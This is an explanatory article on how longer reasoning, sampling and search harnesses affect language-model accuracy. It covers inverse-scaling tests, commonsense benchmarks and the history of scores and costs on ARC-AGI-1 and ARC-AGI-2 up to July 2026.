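More reasoning soon stops helping. When Zhao and colleagues increased o4-mini's reasoning more than eightfold, its accuracy barely changed. Extra reasoning often led to more wrong answers. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 points between low and high effort, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort.

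They give a mathematical reason for this limit. Take an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, which can't be inferred from anything else. Let A be the right answer among m equally likely candidates, M the trained model, and R the answer it gives after any amount of reasoning or resampling. Then

Pr(R ≠ A) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m

Here I(A; M) is the amount of information about the answer that training left in the model. If that is zero and there are 1,000 candidates, the model will be wrong at least 90% of the time however long it reasons. With two candidates the right-hand side is never above zero, so the formula puts no limit on WinoGrande or PIQA. Common sense also isn't arbitrary in this way, since a model can work some of it out from other things it has learned. But on any question, reasoning can only rearrange what the model already holds or what the prompt supplies.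 Web search can add new information, and longer reasoning did help when it was available. It raised GPT-5 mini's score on a set of hard research questions from 41.2% to 53.0% with a search tool, and didn't improve it at all without one.

### Simple questions that longer reasoning spoils

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which more reasoning lowers accuracy. Their simplest questions begin with something like "You have an apple and an orange" and end by asking how many fruits you have, with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities in between. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. When the irrelevant material was Python code, it fell to about 80%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed less on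 the probability version and improved with longer reasoning on the code version.

Another set of questions imitates famous puzzles. One gives a 50.7% chance that two people in a room of n share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the Birthday Paradox and began solving that instead. Adding irrelevant statements to these questions tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3, apparently because the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise.

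Longer reasoning also made some models worse at predicting students' grades from their habits. Study hours were by far the best predictor, and Claude Opus 4 relied on them when it answered without reasoning. As it reasoned longer, it relied more on sleep and stress, which seem relevant but predicted little in this data. Including a few worked examples in the prompt mostly corrected this.

The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They either asked for a particular reasoning budget, or drew five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the fruit questions with five irrelevant statements fell from 70% to 30%, but only in the comparison of short and long answers, where an answer may have been long because the attempt had already gone wrong. Claude Opus 4's accuracy declined under both methods, which is better evidence that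 length itself does harm. However, these questions were built to produce the effect, and on ordinary arithmetic tests accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer.

The phrase "inverse scaling" comes from earlier work on model size. The Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. When Gema and colleagues gave reasoning models those tasks, longer reasoning did very little harm, and they take this to mean that size and reasoning length fail in different ways. A likely explanation is that a larger model has absorbed the patterns in its training text more thoroughly, including misleading ones. For example, it knows a famous saying better and may be more inclined to finish it in the usual way when the instructions ask for a different ending. Longer reasoning doesn't change the weights, so it doesn't strengthen that tendency, and it gives the model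 a chance to notice the instruction. Long reasoning instead does harm through the text the model writes. A model that would have answered "two" straight away can be misled by a page of its own calculations about irrelevant probabilities.

### Why commonsense scores barely move

One possible reason for the flat scores in Sprague and colleagues' commonsense tests is that the models had little left to gain, which is true of some of the tests. On PIQA, where people score somewhere over 92%, GPT-4o scored 95.5% by answering directly and 95.9% with a chain of thought. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B answer 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, 20 times each, and sorted the questions by how often it was right. Spending 15 to 20 times more computation, on votes and on debates between copies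 of the model, added 2.2 points on the easy questions and 9.0 on the hard ones. But the easy questions started at 94.4%, so those 2.2 points removed about two-fifths of the remaining errors, against a tenth on the hard questions. The baseline already included a chain of thought, so the experiment measures the gain from extra computation, not the gain from reasoning over answering directly. It does show that a high starting score can make a useful method's gain look small.

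A ceiling effect can't explain the weaker models' results, though. Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.9% on CommonsenseQA without chain of thought and 68.5% with it.

Chain of thought can't help when a question's answer key is wrong or ambiguous, as is the case for some HellaSwag questions. But people reach 94.0% on WinoGrande, so faulty questions can explain only a small part of why the 14 models averaged 71.8% there. They matter more for the strongest models, such as GPT-4o, whose 89.7% is about 4 points below the human score. To know how many of the questions that strong models still miss have a defensible answer key, someone would have to check them by hand.

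Most of the results fit the explanation that a commonsense question usually needs one piece of knowledge, which a model either finds in a single pass or doesn't have. If the model finds it, it doesn't need written steps. If the knowledge is missing, written steps can't supply it, but a larger model may well have learned it. This would account for both columns of changes in the first table. It also predicts gains where a model has the pieces but must combine them, which is where gains appear, in StrategyQA and FRAMES. WinoGrande may partly fit this pattern, since a model can try each noun in the gap and compare the results.

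Memorisation could produce the same result, since a model that had memorised the answers would find them in one pass and gain nothing from reasoning. Sprague and colleagues acknowledge that some of their models may have seen the questions in training. Averaging over 14 models reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

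## Why did bigger pretrained models keep failing the ARC grid puzzles?

Bigger models did better on commonsense questions, probably because they contained more knowledge of the world, but ARC puzzles require almost none. Between 2020 and early 2025, developers trained far bigger models, but scores on ARC-AGI-1 hardly improved.

### The record

The table lists language models that developers had not trained to reason at length. Training compute is in units of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

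| Model | Estimated training compute | ARC-AGI-1 | Tries allowed | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.03 | 0% | not stated | – |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 | near 0% | not stated | – |
| Gemini 1.5 | 1.6 | 4.5% | 1 | – |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 5% | 1 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 | 14% | 1 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4, perhaps far more | 10.3% | 2 | 0.0% |
| Grok 3 | 46 | 5.5% | 2 | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no estimate | 4.4% | 2 | 0.0% |

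The GPT-3 and GPT-4 scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) gives the three one-try scores. ARC Prize (2025) published GPT-4.5's result when it launched ARC-AGI-2. The Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick results are in ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. The compute estimates are from Epoch AI, except GPT-3's, which OpenAI published.

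GPT-4o used about 120 times as much training compute as GPT-3 and scored five points more on the ARC puzzles. In their ARC-AGI-2 paper, Chollet and colleagues write that developers scaled up base language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but that count must start from a model much smaller than GPT-3. Five points is a small gain for either increase.

Among the later models, compute doesn't predict the order of the scores. Grok 3 used about 12 times as much as GPT-4o and scored about the same, even with an extra try. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used roughly as much as GPT-4o and scored nearly three times as high, so its data or fine-tuning probably mattered more than its size. Some of these compute estimates are weak, though. Epoch inferred the figures for Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and apparently GPT-4.5 from the models' scores on other tests, so they partly reflect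 those scores. This method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch rates its Grok 3 figure as high-precision, and Grok 3 is the clearest case of a lot of compute improving the score very little.

Scale helped more on easier puzzles. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency*, gave several models 100 puzzles from ARC's public training set. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 solved 5% and the 70-billion version 9%, while GPT-3.5 solved 6% and GPT-4o 19%. Fine-tuning the small Llama on other ARC puzzles also raised its score to 9%, matching the model nearly nine times its size. Because the puzzles are public, GPT-4o may have memorized some of the ones it solved.

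On ARC-AGI-2, scores stayed flat as pretrained models grew. Besides the three models in the table, the news site The Decoder lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2 at zero without reasoning. But these zeros are weak evidence about pretraining in particular, because reasoning systems also scored in single digits in the spring of 2025. Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise.

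### GPT-4.5 as a natural experiment

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the closest thing to a clean test of pretraining at the largest scale. OpenAI described it as its largest model but, as Axios reported, declined to give its size or the computing resources behind it. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, found that it shared nearly all its main characteristics with GPT-4o, including the training cutoff date. It cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o per input token. It was not a reasoning model, so any gain over GPT-4o should come mostly from pretraining.

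How much more pretraining GPT-4.5 had than GPT-4 is uncertain. Willison quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who put it at ten times as much. Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations is only three times GPT-4's total, but using it here would be circular if Epoch inferred it from benchmark scores. On a separate page about OpenAI's spending, Epoch says it has better evidence about the hardware, which it puts at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. If each chip sustained a third of its peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total would be between 1 and 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 5 to 23 times GPT-4's. Karpathy's figure falls inside that range.

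GPT-4.5 solved 10.3% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with two tries at each, while GPT-4o solved 5% with one. With the same number of tries, the gain would be about five points at most. That is five puzzles in a set of 100, and luck could explain much of it.

The extra pretraining did help on other tasks. Willison reports that GPT-4.5's rate of made-up answers on SimpleQA was 37.1%, down from GPT-4o's 61.8%, and that it scored 45% on a coding test, up from GPT-4o's 23.1%. Karpathy found everything slightly better, in ways that were hard to point to. GPT-4.5 knew more and coded better but still failed nine grid puzzles in ten, which is good evidence that the puzzles require something else. Chollet drew this conclusion in a 2025 talk, which The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* summarises, and he compared GPT-4.5's 10% with human scores above 95%. The average online worker scored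 64.2%, which is also far above GPT-4.5's score.

If each further tenfold increase in compute added another five points, matching that average worker would take about eleven such increases. This extrapolation deserves little weight, because straight-line forecasts for HellaSwag also implied absurd amounts of compute, and they failed because developers changed their methods. OpenAI changed its methods here too. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI put its effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Epoch roughly estimates that this kind of training achieves the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining.

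### Chollet's explanation: fetching without combining

According to Chollet, a language model absorbs millions of small programs from human writing during pretraining. He calls them vector programs because they exist as patterns of numbers, not as code. The prompt determines which program the model fetches and runs on the input. He calls this process "memorize, fetch, apply" and says it can reach any level of skill at any task, given the right training text.

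A new kind of task also requires a model to combine stored pieces into a new program. In the puzzle where each black cell becomes a black block and each grey cell becomes a checkerboard, a model may well have stored how to enlarge a grid and how to draw a checkerboard. But the rule that combines them is specific to this puzzle, so the model can't retrieve it. Chollet thinks language models had more than enough pieces but no way to combine them while answering. Training a bigger model adds pieces, which raises scores on any test that resembles the training text but leaves ARC scores almost unchanged.

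Chollet offers this as a mental model, without claiming to have found such programs in anyone's weights. It also fits the puzzles less well than one might expect. According to Chollet and colleagues, a single high-level transformation, such as "objects fall down", is enough for most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, puts most of them at one or two reasoning steps. There isn't much to combine in such puzzles, so if combining were the whole difficulty, a model with a huge store of pieces should have solved a good share of them. "Objects fall down" may itself be a combination (find the objects, find the direction, stop at the obstacle), but counting it as one makes the explanation hard to test, because any puzzle that a model fails can then be called a new combination after the fact.

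### Other reasons a model might fail

A language model usually receives a grid as rows of numbers. In a grid 30 columns wide, cells that touch side by side are next to each other in the text, but cells that touch vertically are about 30 numbers apart. The parts of a shape that people see at a glance can therefore be far apart in the model's input.

A model that answers directly also has to start writing the output grid at once, so it has only one pass through its network to work out the rule before it commits to the first cell.

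The scoring is another reason, because one wrong cell fails the whole answer. If a model gets each cell right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets a grid of n cells right with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, that is about 37% for a grid of 100 cells and 0.01% for a grid of 900.

Experiments by Wu and colleagues help separate these explanations. They went through the ARC puzzles by hand, picked out six basic operations that make up most of the rules, and wrote 100 puzzles for each. Every puzzle uses only one operation, so a solver doesn't have to combine operations. "Mirror" adds a reflection next to the original grid, and "scale" builds a large grid out of copies of a small one. For the last column of the table, the researchers replaced the rows of numbers with a written description that uses coordinates.

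| Operation | Llama 3, 8 billion | Llama 3, 70 billion | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, grids in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change colour | 39 | 92 | 98 | 99 |
| Fill a closed shape | 63 | 64 | 96 | 72 |
| Copy a shape | 4 | 4 | 15 | 40 |
| Move a shape | 1 | 8 | 13 | 53 |
| Mirror | 2 | 7 | 12 | 30 |
| Scale | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Errors in single cells can't be the main obstacle. Puzzles that involve changing a colour or filling a shape also require a completely correct output grid, and GPT-4o solved 98% and 96% of them, respectively. In the moving puzzles, every grid it wrote had the right dimensions, but only 13% were correct.

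The way the grid is written matters much more. With the same weights, GPT-4o's score rose from 13% to 53% on moving and from 15% to 40% on copying when the grid was described in words. Smaller grids roughly doubled both scores. *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2023) found something similar with GPT-4, which solved only 13 of 50 very straightforward puzzles written as text. When an outside tool supplied a description of the objects in each grid, GPT-4 solved nearly twice as many. It also did better on one-dimensional puzzles, where cells that are adjacent in the picture are always adjacent in the text.

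GPT-4o could read the rows of numbers when a question was directly about them. It gave a grid's size correctly every time, and scored 91% both on locating a shape's corners and on swapping rows with columns. But it couldn't reliably use the shapes while also working out a rule. Showing it pictures instead didn't help. It solved 19 of the 100 public puzzles from text and at most one from images alone, though that may only show how badly it read images. The gain from describing puzzles in words overstates the model's ability, because finding the objects is part of solving the puzzle, and a description that names an object and gives its coordinates removes that step.

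The evidence for a limit on steps in a single pass is weaker. GPT-4o solved 24% of the puzzles in which a shape moves up by one cell and 17% of those in which it moves up by three. But it solved 26% when the shape moved up by two cells and only 9% when it moved one cell diagonally. A diagonal move is one step up and one across, so both moves take two steps, and the number of steps doesn't explain the gap. Writing order also matters. GPT-4o solved 28% of small puzzles that put the reflection to the right of the original and 13% of those that put it to the left. Models write each row from left to right, so when the reflection is on the left, GPT-4o has to write the reversed half first, instead of reversing cells it has just written.

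### Testing the combination itself

Wu and colleagues also wrote 100 puzzles that each require both moving and copying. GPT-4o solved 2% of them, compared with 13% for moving alone and 15% for copying alone, and the researchers concluded that language models have a limited ability to combine operations. These scores are weak evidence for that conclusion, because a model with no special trouble combining operations, which simply had to get both parts right, would also solve about 2% (15% of 13%). After fine-tuning on both operations, Llama 3 scored 26% on moving, 27% on copying and 5% on the combination. Multiplying the first two scores predicts 7%, and with 100 puzzles the difference between 5% and 7% is too small to be meaningful.

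Another of their results fits Chollet's explanation better. They fine-tuned the small Llama 3 on all six operations. Its score rose from 1% to 78% on scaling, from 39% to 98% on colour changes, and from 2% to 27% on mirroring, but its score on the real ARC puzzles fell from 5% to 2%. A model that could combine operations should have gained something from getting better at the individual ones. The experiment isn't decisive, because the fine-tuned model still failed more than 80% of the moving and copying puzzles, and fine-tuning on a narrow set can damage a model's other skills.

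The flat curve may also come from errors that compound across operations. If a model carries out each operation correctly with probability s, it solves a puzzle that needs k operations with probability sᵏ. Suppose a bigger model raises s from 0.13 to 0.3. Its score rises 17 points on one-operation puzzles but only 7 points, from 2% to 9%, on two-operation puzzles. The curve looks flat for a long time and then climbs steeply, since at s = 0.9 the model solves 81% of the two-operation puzzles. Enough pretraining would eventually raise scores by itself if errors compound, but not if models can only fetch. GPT-4.5's 10.3% is compatible with both explanations, and newer models with their thinking turned off are a better test.

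Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, are closer to the multiplying view. They argue that models often have the latent capacity to solve ARC puzzles, and that the hard part is getting them to use it reliably. Their method searches for the answer grids to which a model assigns the highest probability, instead of generating just one, and then uses the same model to choose among them. If they are right, testing a model on a single direct answer underestimates what it learned in pretraining.

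### What blind search could do

Icecuber, a program that used no language model, did better on these puzzles than GPT-4.5, which came out years later. It won the first ARC competition in 2020, solving 20% of the hidden puzzles. On the semi-private set, it solved 17.0%, while GPT-4.5 scored 10.3%.

Entries of this type rely on brute-force program search. A programmer writes a list of basic grid operations, and the computer tries them singly, then in pairs, then in threes, and keeps any sequence that fits the demonstrations. With 100 operations there are 10,000 possible pairs, a million sequences of three and ten billion sequences of five. The method therefore works on puzzles with short rules but soon becomes infeasible as the rules get longer.

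Chollet and colleagues report that the 2020 entries together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, counting every puzzle that at least one team solved. Most of the successful entries used some form of this search. ARC Prize has since written that basic enumeration could achieve up to 50%, which overstates the method's performance because no single program came close to that score. Pooling also helps with newer methods. In late 2024, a large ensemble of low-cost competition entries reached 81% on the hidden set, when the best single entry had 55.5%.

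Even with that discount, the 49% is a problem for the test. ARC-AGI-1 was supposed to measure how efficiently a system handles novelty, and Chollet and colleagues concede that nearly half of its hidden puzzles may yield to computing power alone. The result is also a problem for bigger models, because brute-force search has no knowledge beyond a list of operations that people wrote. But search can try a rule, check the result against the demonstrations and try another, which a model that answers directly can't do. So the search results support Chollet's claim that the language models lacked the ability to combine known pieces at the moment of answering. They also show that, on many of these puzzles, combining the pieces took little intelligence.

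For ARC-AGI-2, the designers removed every puzzle that a 2020 entry had solved and wrote new ones with longer rules. In some, the solver places objects one after another, and each position depends on where the last object went. Icecuber's score fell from 17.0% to 1.6%. The removed puzzles were probably also among the easiest for a language model, so GPT-4.5's fall from 10.3% to 0.0% is partly due to how the designers chose the new set.

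## What raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2?

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built a system that combined a language model's knowledge with the trial and error of blind search. GPT-4o wrote programs, and the system ran them to check them. It scored 43% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set, the 100 unpublished puzzles that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. Icecuber had scored 17% on the same set, and GPT-4o by itself 5%.

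Greenblatt did not change GPT-4o's weights, so neither pretraining nor fine-tuning can explain the 38-point gain. This is the clearest evidence on these puzzles of the effect of test-time compute.

### Thousands of programs from one model

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction and analogy, describes the method in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*. The method starts with a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, roughly the length of a 50-page thesis. The prompt shows each grid as a picture and in several text formats, lists the differences between grids, and includes examples of step-by-step reasoning that Greenblatt wrote by hand. It tells GPT-4o to reason about the rule and then about how to code it before writing a Python program.

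The system repeats this until it has about 5,000 programs for the puzzle. It picks the 12 most promising, shows GPT-4o how each one's output differs from the correct demonstration grid, and asks for corrections, which yields about 3,000 more programs. It then runs the programs that get the demonstrations right on the test input and submits the three most common outputs.

Greenblatt reported 50% on 100 randomly chosen puzzles from the public evaluation set, with a standard error of 5 points. ARC Prize verified scores of 42% on the public set and 43% on the semi-private set, according to its *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. The 43% came from 2,048 programs per puzzle, about a quarter of the full budget.

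He also measured how accuracy changed with the number of programs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the result as log-linear, meaning each doubling of the number of programs adds about the same number of points. ARC Prize estimated that beating the test this way, by reaching 85%, would take over 100 million programs per puzzle. Going from 2,048 to 100 million takes about 15.6 doublings, which implies about 2.7 points per doubling. Extending the same line back to a single program per puzzle gives a score of about 13%, compared with 5% for GPT-4o's direct answers. This suggests that the prompt and the switch to code supplied roughly 8 of the 38 points gained, and the extra tries supplied the other 30.

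A simple model shows why the line might be straight. Suppose GPT-4o has a chance p of writing a correct program for a particular puzzle on each try. The chance that at least one of k tries is correct is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 2,048 tries, this probability is 87% for a puzzle where p is one in a thousand, and 2% where p is one in a hundred thousand. So k tries solve most puzzles where p is well above 1/k and few where it is well below. Each doubling of k makes the next-hardest band of puzzles solvable. If the bands hold roughly equal numbers of puzzles, the score rises by about the same amount each time.

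This also gives a way to compare a better model with a bigger search. If a new model were ten times as likely to write the right program for every puzzle, it would reach the old score with a tenth of the tries, or score about 9 points higher with the same number. This estimate doesn't account for the vote, which can pick the wrong answer when many faulty programs happen to fit the demonstrations.

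Later work also found that more search can make up for a weaker model. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) gave several models one try at writing a program for each ARC-AGI-1 test puzzle. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 20.75%, GPT-4.1 solved 8%, and the open Qwen-2.5-Coder models solved between 1% and 2.25%. With a budget of 6,000 programs per puzzle, the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat GPT-4.1's single try, and the largest Qwen models beat Claude's. The comparison favours the Qwen models because Claude and GPT-4.1 got no search. Pourcel and colleagues add that gains from search are usually logarithmic and that the base model ultimately limits them.

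Mitchell doubted that the method involves any abstraction. She compared it to chess programs, which search huge numbers of positions, whereas a good human player recognises the kind of position and considers only a few moves. She argued that the better someone is at abstraction, the less they need to search. This is a fair objection to treating the 43% score as a measure of intelligence. But GPT-4o's programs were much better guesses than blind enumeration would produce, which is probably why a few thousand of them beat Icecuber by 26 points.

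### From o1-preview to o3-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024. ARC Prize tested it with the same prompt it had used for GPT-4o. o1-preview scored 18% on the semi-private set, compared with 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. On 100 puzzles, a four-point lead could easily be luck. o1-preview also took 4.2 minutes per puzzle, while Claude took 18 seconds. At this stage, training a model to reason had helped much less than having a model without that training write thousands of programs.

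Three months later, ARC Prize tested o3-preview at two settings that OpenAI chose. The settings differed in how many answers the system generated for each puzzle before selecting one.

| Answers drawn per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Cost per puzzle | Semi-private set | Public evaluation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 335,000 | $26 | 75.7% | 82.8% |
| 1,024 | 57 million | $4,560 | 87.5% | 91.5% |

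The token and cost figures are for the semi-private set. ARC Prize now prices these runs at the rate OpenAI later charged for o3-pro, so its cost figures are far below the $200 and $20,000 in the ARC-AGI-2 paper. The token counts are more reliable than any of the dollar figures. Both settings used about 56,000 tokens per answer, so the more expensive run generated more answers of about the same length.

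The expensive run used about 172 times as much computation, or 7.4 doublings, and gained 11.8 points. That is 1.6 points per doubling, a little over half of what Greenblatt's curve implies. But o3-preview started at 75.7%, so it had only 24.3 points left to gain, and the puzzles it still missed were probably the hardest. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that o3-preview benefits less from extra samples. They removed about half of its errors.

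Two measurements are also too few to show how the score changed with the number of samples. It may have climbed steadily up to 1,024 samples, or it may have reached 87% at 50 and stayed there. OpenAI hasn't explained how the system chose among its answers. If it picked the most common grid, extra samples would stop helping once that grid was clear. Chollet guessed that o3-preview searched over chains of thought with another model evaluating them, but he said this was speculation.

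Most of the progress did not require o3-preview's expensive setting. The score rose from 18% for o1-preview to 75.7% for o3-preview with six samples. No experiment shows how much of this gain came from better training and how much from more computation per puzzle. ARC Prize credited the architecture and wrote that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced such results. This was right about pretraining, as GPT-4.5's results later showed, but Greenblatt had already raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43% with more compute at test time.

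OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize did not get to test a version without that training, so fine-tuning contributed some unknown part of the 75.7%. The rules allow this training, since the public training puzzles exist to teach solvers the format and the basic concepts, and the competition entrants trained on them too.

### The same model at several effort settings

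The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from o3-preview. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model accepted images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products but hadn't trained it directly on ARC puzzles. Users also couldn't buy as much test-time compute as o3-preview had used. Any of these changes could have lowered the score, so the drop can't be attributed to the lack of ARC training alone.

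The released models are more useful for comparing scores at different levels of reasoning effort, because users can set how long the models reason. The table combines ARC Prize's April results with the high-effort scores it published about two months later.

| Model and test | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, ARC-AGI-1 | 41% | 53% | 60.8% |
| o4-mini, ARC-AGI-1 | 21% | 42% | 58.7% |
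| o3, ARC-AGI-2 | 1.9% | 2.9% | 6.5% |
| o4-mini, ARC-AGI-2 | 1.6% | 2.3% | 6.1% |

On ARC-AGI-1, more reasoning nearly tripled o4-mini's score and brought it level with the larger o3. If OpenAI didn't update the models between the two rounds of testing, the gain must have come from test-time compute. The April results for high effort were unusable because most requests timed out. o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and its 82% accuracy on those isn't a reliable estimate for the full set, because answers to the easier puzzles came back first.

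Spending more didn't always raise scores. At its high setting, o3-pro cost $4.16 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1, about eight times as much as o3, but scored slightly lower, at 59.3%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores typically level off as reasoning time increases.

The ARC-AGI-2 rows show that in the spring of 2025 extra reasoning couldn't make up for a weak starting point. Both models gained about 4.5 points, to scores barely above the 5% that ARC Prize treats as noise. A later open model gained much more from the same kind of setting. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that in ARC Prize's measurements it scored 22.8% on the semi-private puzzles at low effort and 42.4% at the highest, for $0.45 per puzzle. In the simple model above, o3's chance of finding the right rule on most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was so small that a few more doublings made no difference,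 while the newer model's chances were high enough for extra computation to help.

### ARC-AGI-2, from 3% to 90%

The table follows ARC-AGI-2 from its first months until July 2026.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| Mid-2025 | o3, high effort | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| Mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4, with thinking | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, high effort | 9.9% | $0.73 |
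| August 2025 | Grok 4, with thinking | about 16% | $2 to $4 |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | not stated |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | above 90% | very low |
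| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | slightly above earlier leaders |

The August 2025 figures are from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and February 2026. For July 2026, Alberto's newsletter piece *OpenAI GPT-5.6* describes the cost as negligible, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the Claude score. NVARC's result is for the fully private puzzles, so it isn't strictly comparable with the rest.

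The clearest gains from test-time compute came from harnesses. These harnesses share a method that Chollet and colleagues call a refinement loop. The system tests candidate rules on the demonstrations and uses the failures as feedback for the next round, until one candidate reproduces every demonstration. Greenblatt's revision step was a single round of this loop.

Later harnesses differ mainly in how they write the rules down. Jeremy Berman's keeps them as instructions in plain English, while Eric Pang's writes Python and builds up a library of useful pieces. English can describe a rule that is awkward to code, but a model has to carry out the instructions and may make mistakes. According to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), Berman's harness with Grok 4 scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with about 16%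 and 68% for Grok 4 by itself. Pang's scored 26.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1, at an estimated $2.56 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1.

Poetiq's harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points at about 38 times the cost, or roughly 4.4 points per doubling of cost. That is more per doubling than either ARC-AGI-1 estimate, perhaps because a model with a 31% baseline has more puzzles left that it can almost solve. Poetiq reported a similar result with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues note that each of these harnesses was built for one kind of task and works only if the underlying model knows enough about that task.

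But most of the climb from 3% to 90% can't have come from spending more on each puzzle. o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro cost between $0.73 and $0.83 per puzzle at the settings in the table, and scored 6.5%, 9.9% and 31% within about half a year. Token prices changed, so the same money may have bought more reasoning from the later models. Even so, o3 at medium effort cost three times as much as Gemini 3 Pro and scored 2.9%. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 30 points higher than Poetiq's harness at less than half the cost.

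The labs may have achieved part of this by building similar loops into their products. Chollet and colleagues expected harness improvements to move behind commercial interfaces, where outsiders can't see them. A customer of Deep Think pays for one answer and doesn't learn how many candidates the system tried. Outsiders can then judge test-time compute only by the cost per puzzle, which also depends on prices and profit margins.

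Costs on ARC-AGI-1 fell even faster. The survey reports that o3-preview's expensive run cost about $4,500 per puzzle, while GPT-5.2 Pro cost $11.64 a year later and scored 90.5%. It attributes most of this 390-fold fall to drawing fewer answers in parallel. The later system needed far fewer attempts to get a slightly higher score, so some of the work that o3-preview did by repetition had moved into the model. Compared with o3-preview's cheaper run, at $26 per puzzle, GPT-5.2 Pro cost only about half as much. ARC Prize says it paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

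In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both at a low price. The same survey had argued in early 2026 that top models were narrowing the gap between the two tests only through enormous spending, and that every type of system scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2. That was reasonable given the data at the time, but the newer results contradict it.

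Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, matching the two people who scored 97% and 98% on a different set of its puzzles, so that test is now closed by either human baseline. On ARC-AGI-2, about 75% of the people who attempted a given puzzle solved it. Gemini 3 Deep Think's score of 84.6% closed the test against the average test-taker in February 2026, about eleven months after its release.

### What changed inside the models

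The comparison at equal prices doesn't show what made the newer models score higher, because developers changed several things at once. GPT-5 is some evidence against pretraining scale as the cause. Epoch AI argues that it took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scored 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.51 per puzzle, compared with 10.3% for GPT-4.5. If GPT-5's pretraining run was smaller, the 55-point gain must have come from some mixture of reinforcement learning, better data and longer reasoning at test time, and the longer reasoning itself depends on reinforcement learning.

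The competition entries are easier to study because their developers published the methods. Between the launch of ARC Prize 2024 and its end, the best score on ARC-AGI-1's private set rose from 33% to 55.5%, largely through program synthesis and test-time training. A team such as MindsAI, which led for most of that period, fine-tunes a language model before the test on many artificial variations of the public training puzzles. During the test, it uses test-time training to train the model further on each new puzzle. Mitchell thought MindsAI's rise from 34% to 43% over several months was due mostly to more fine-tuning before the test and more training during it.

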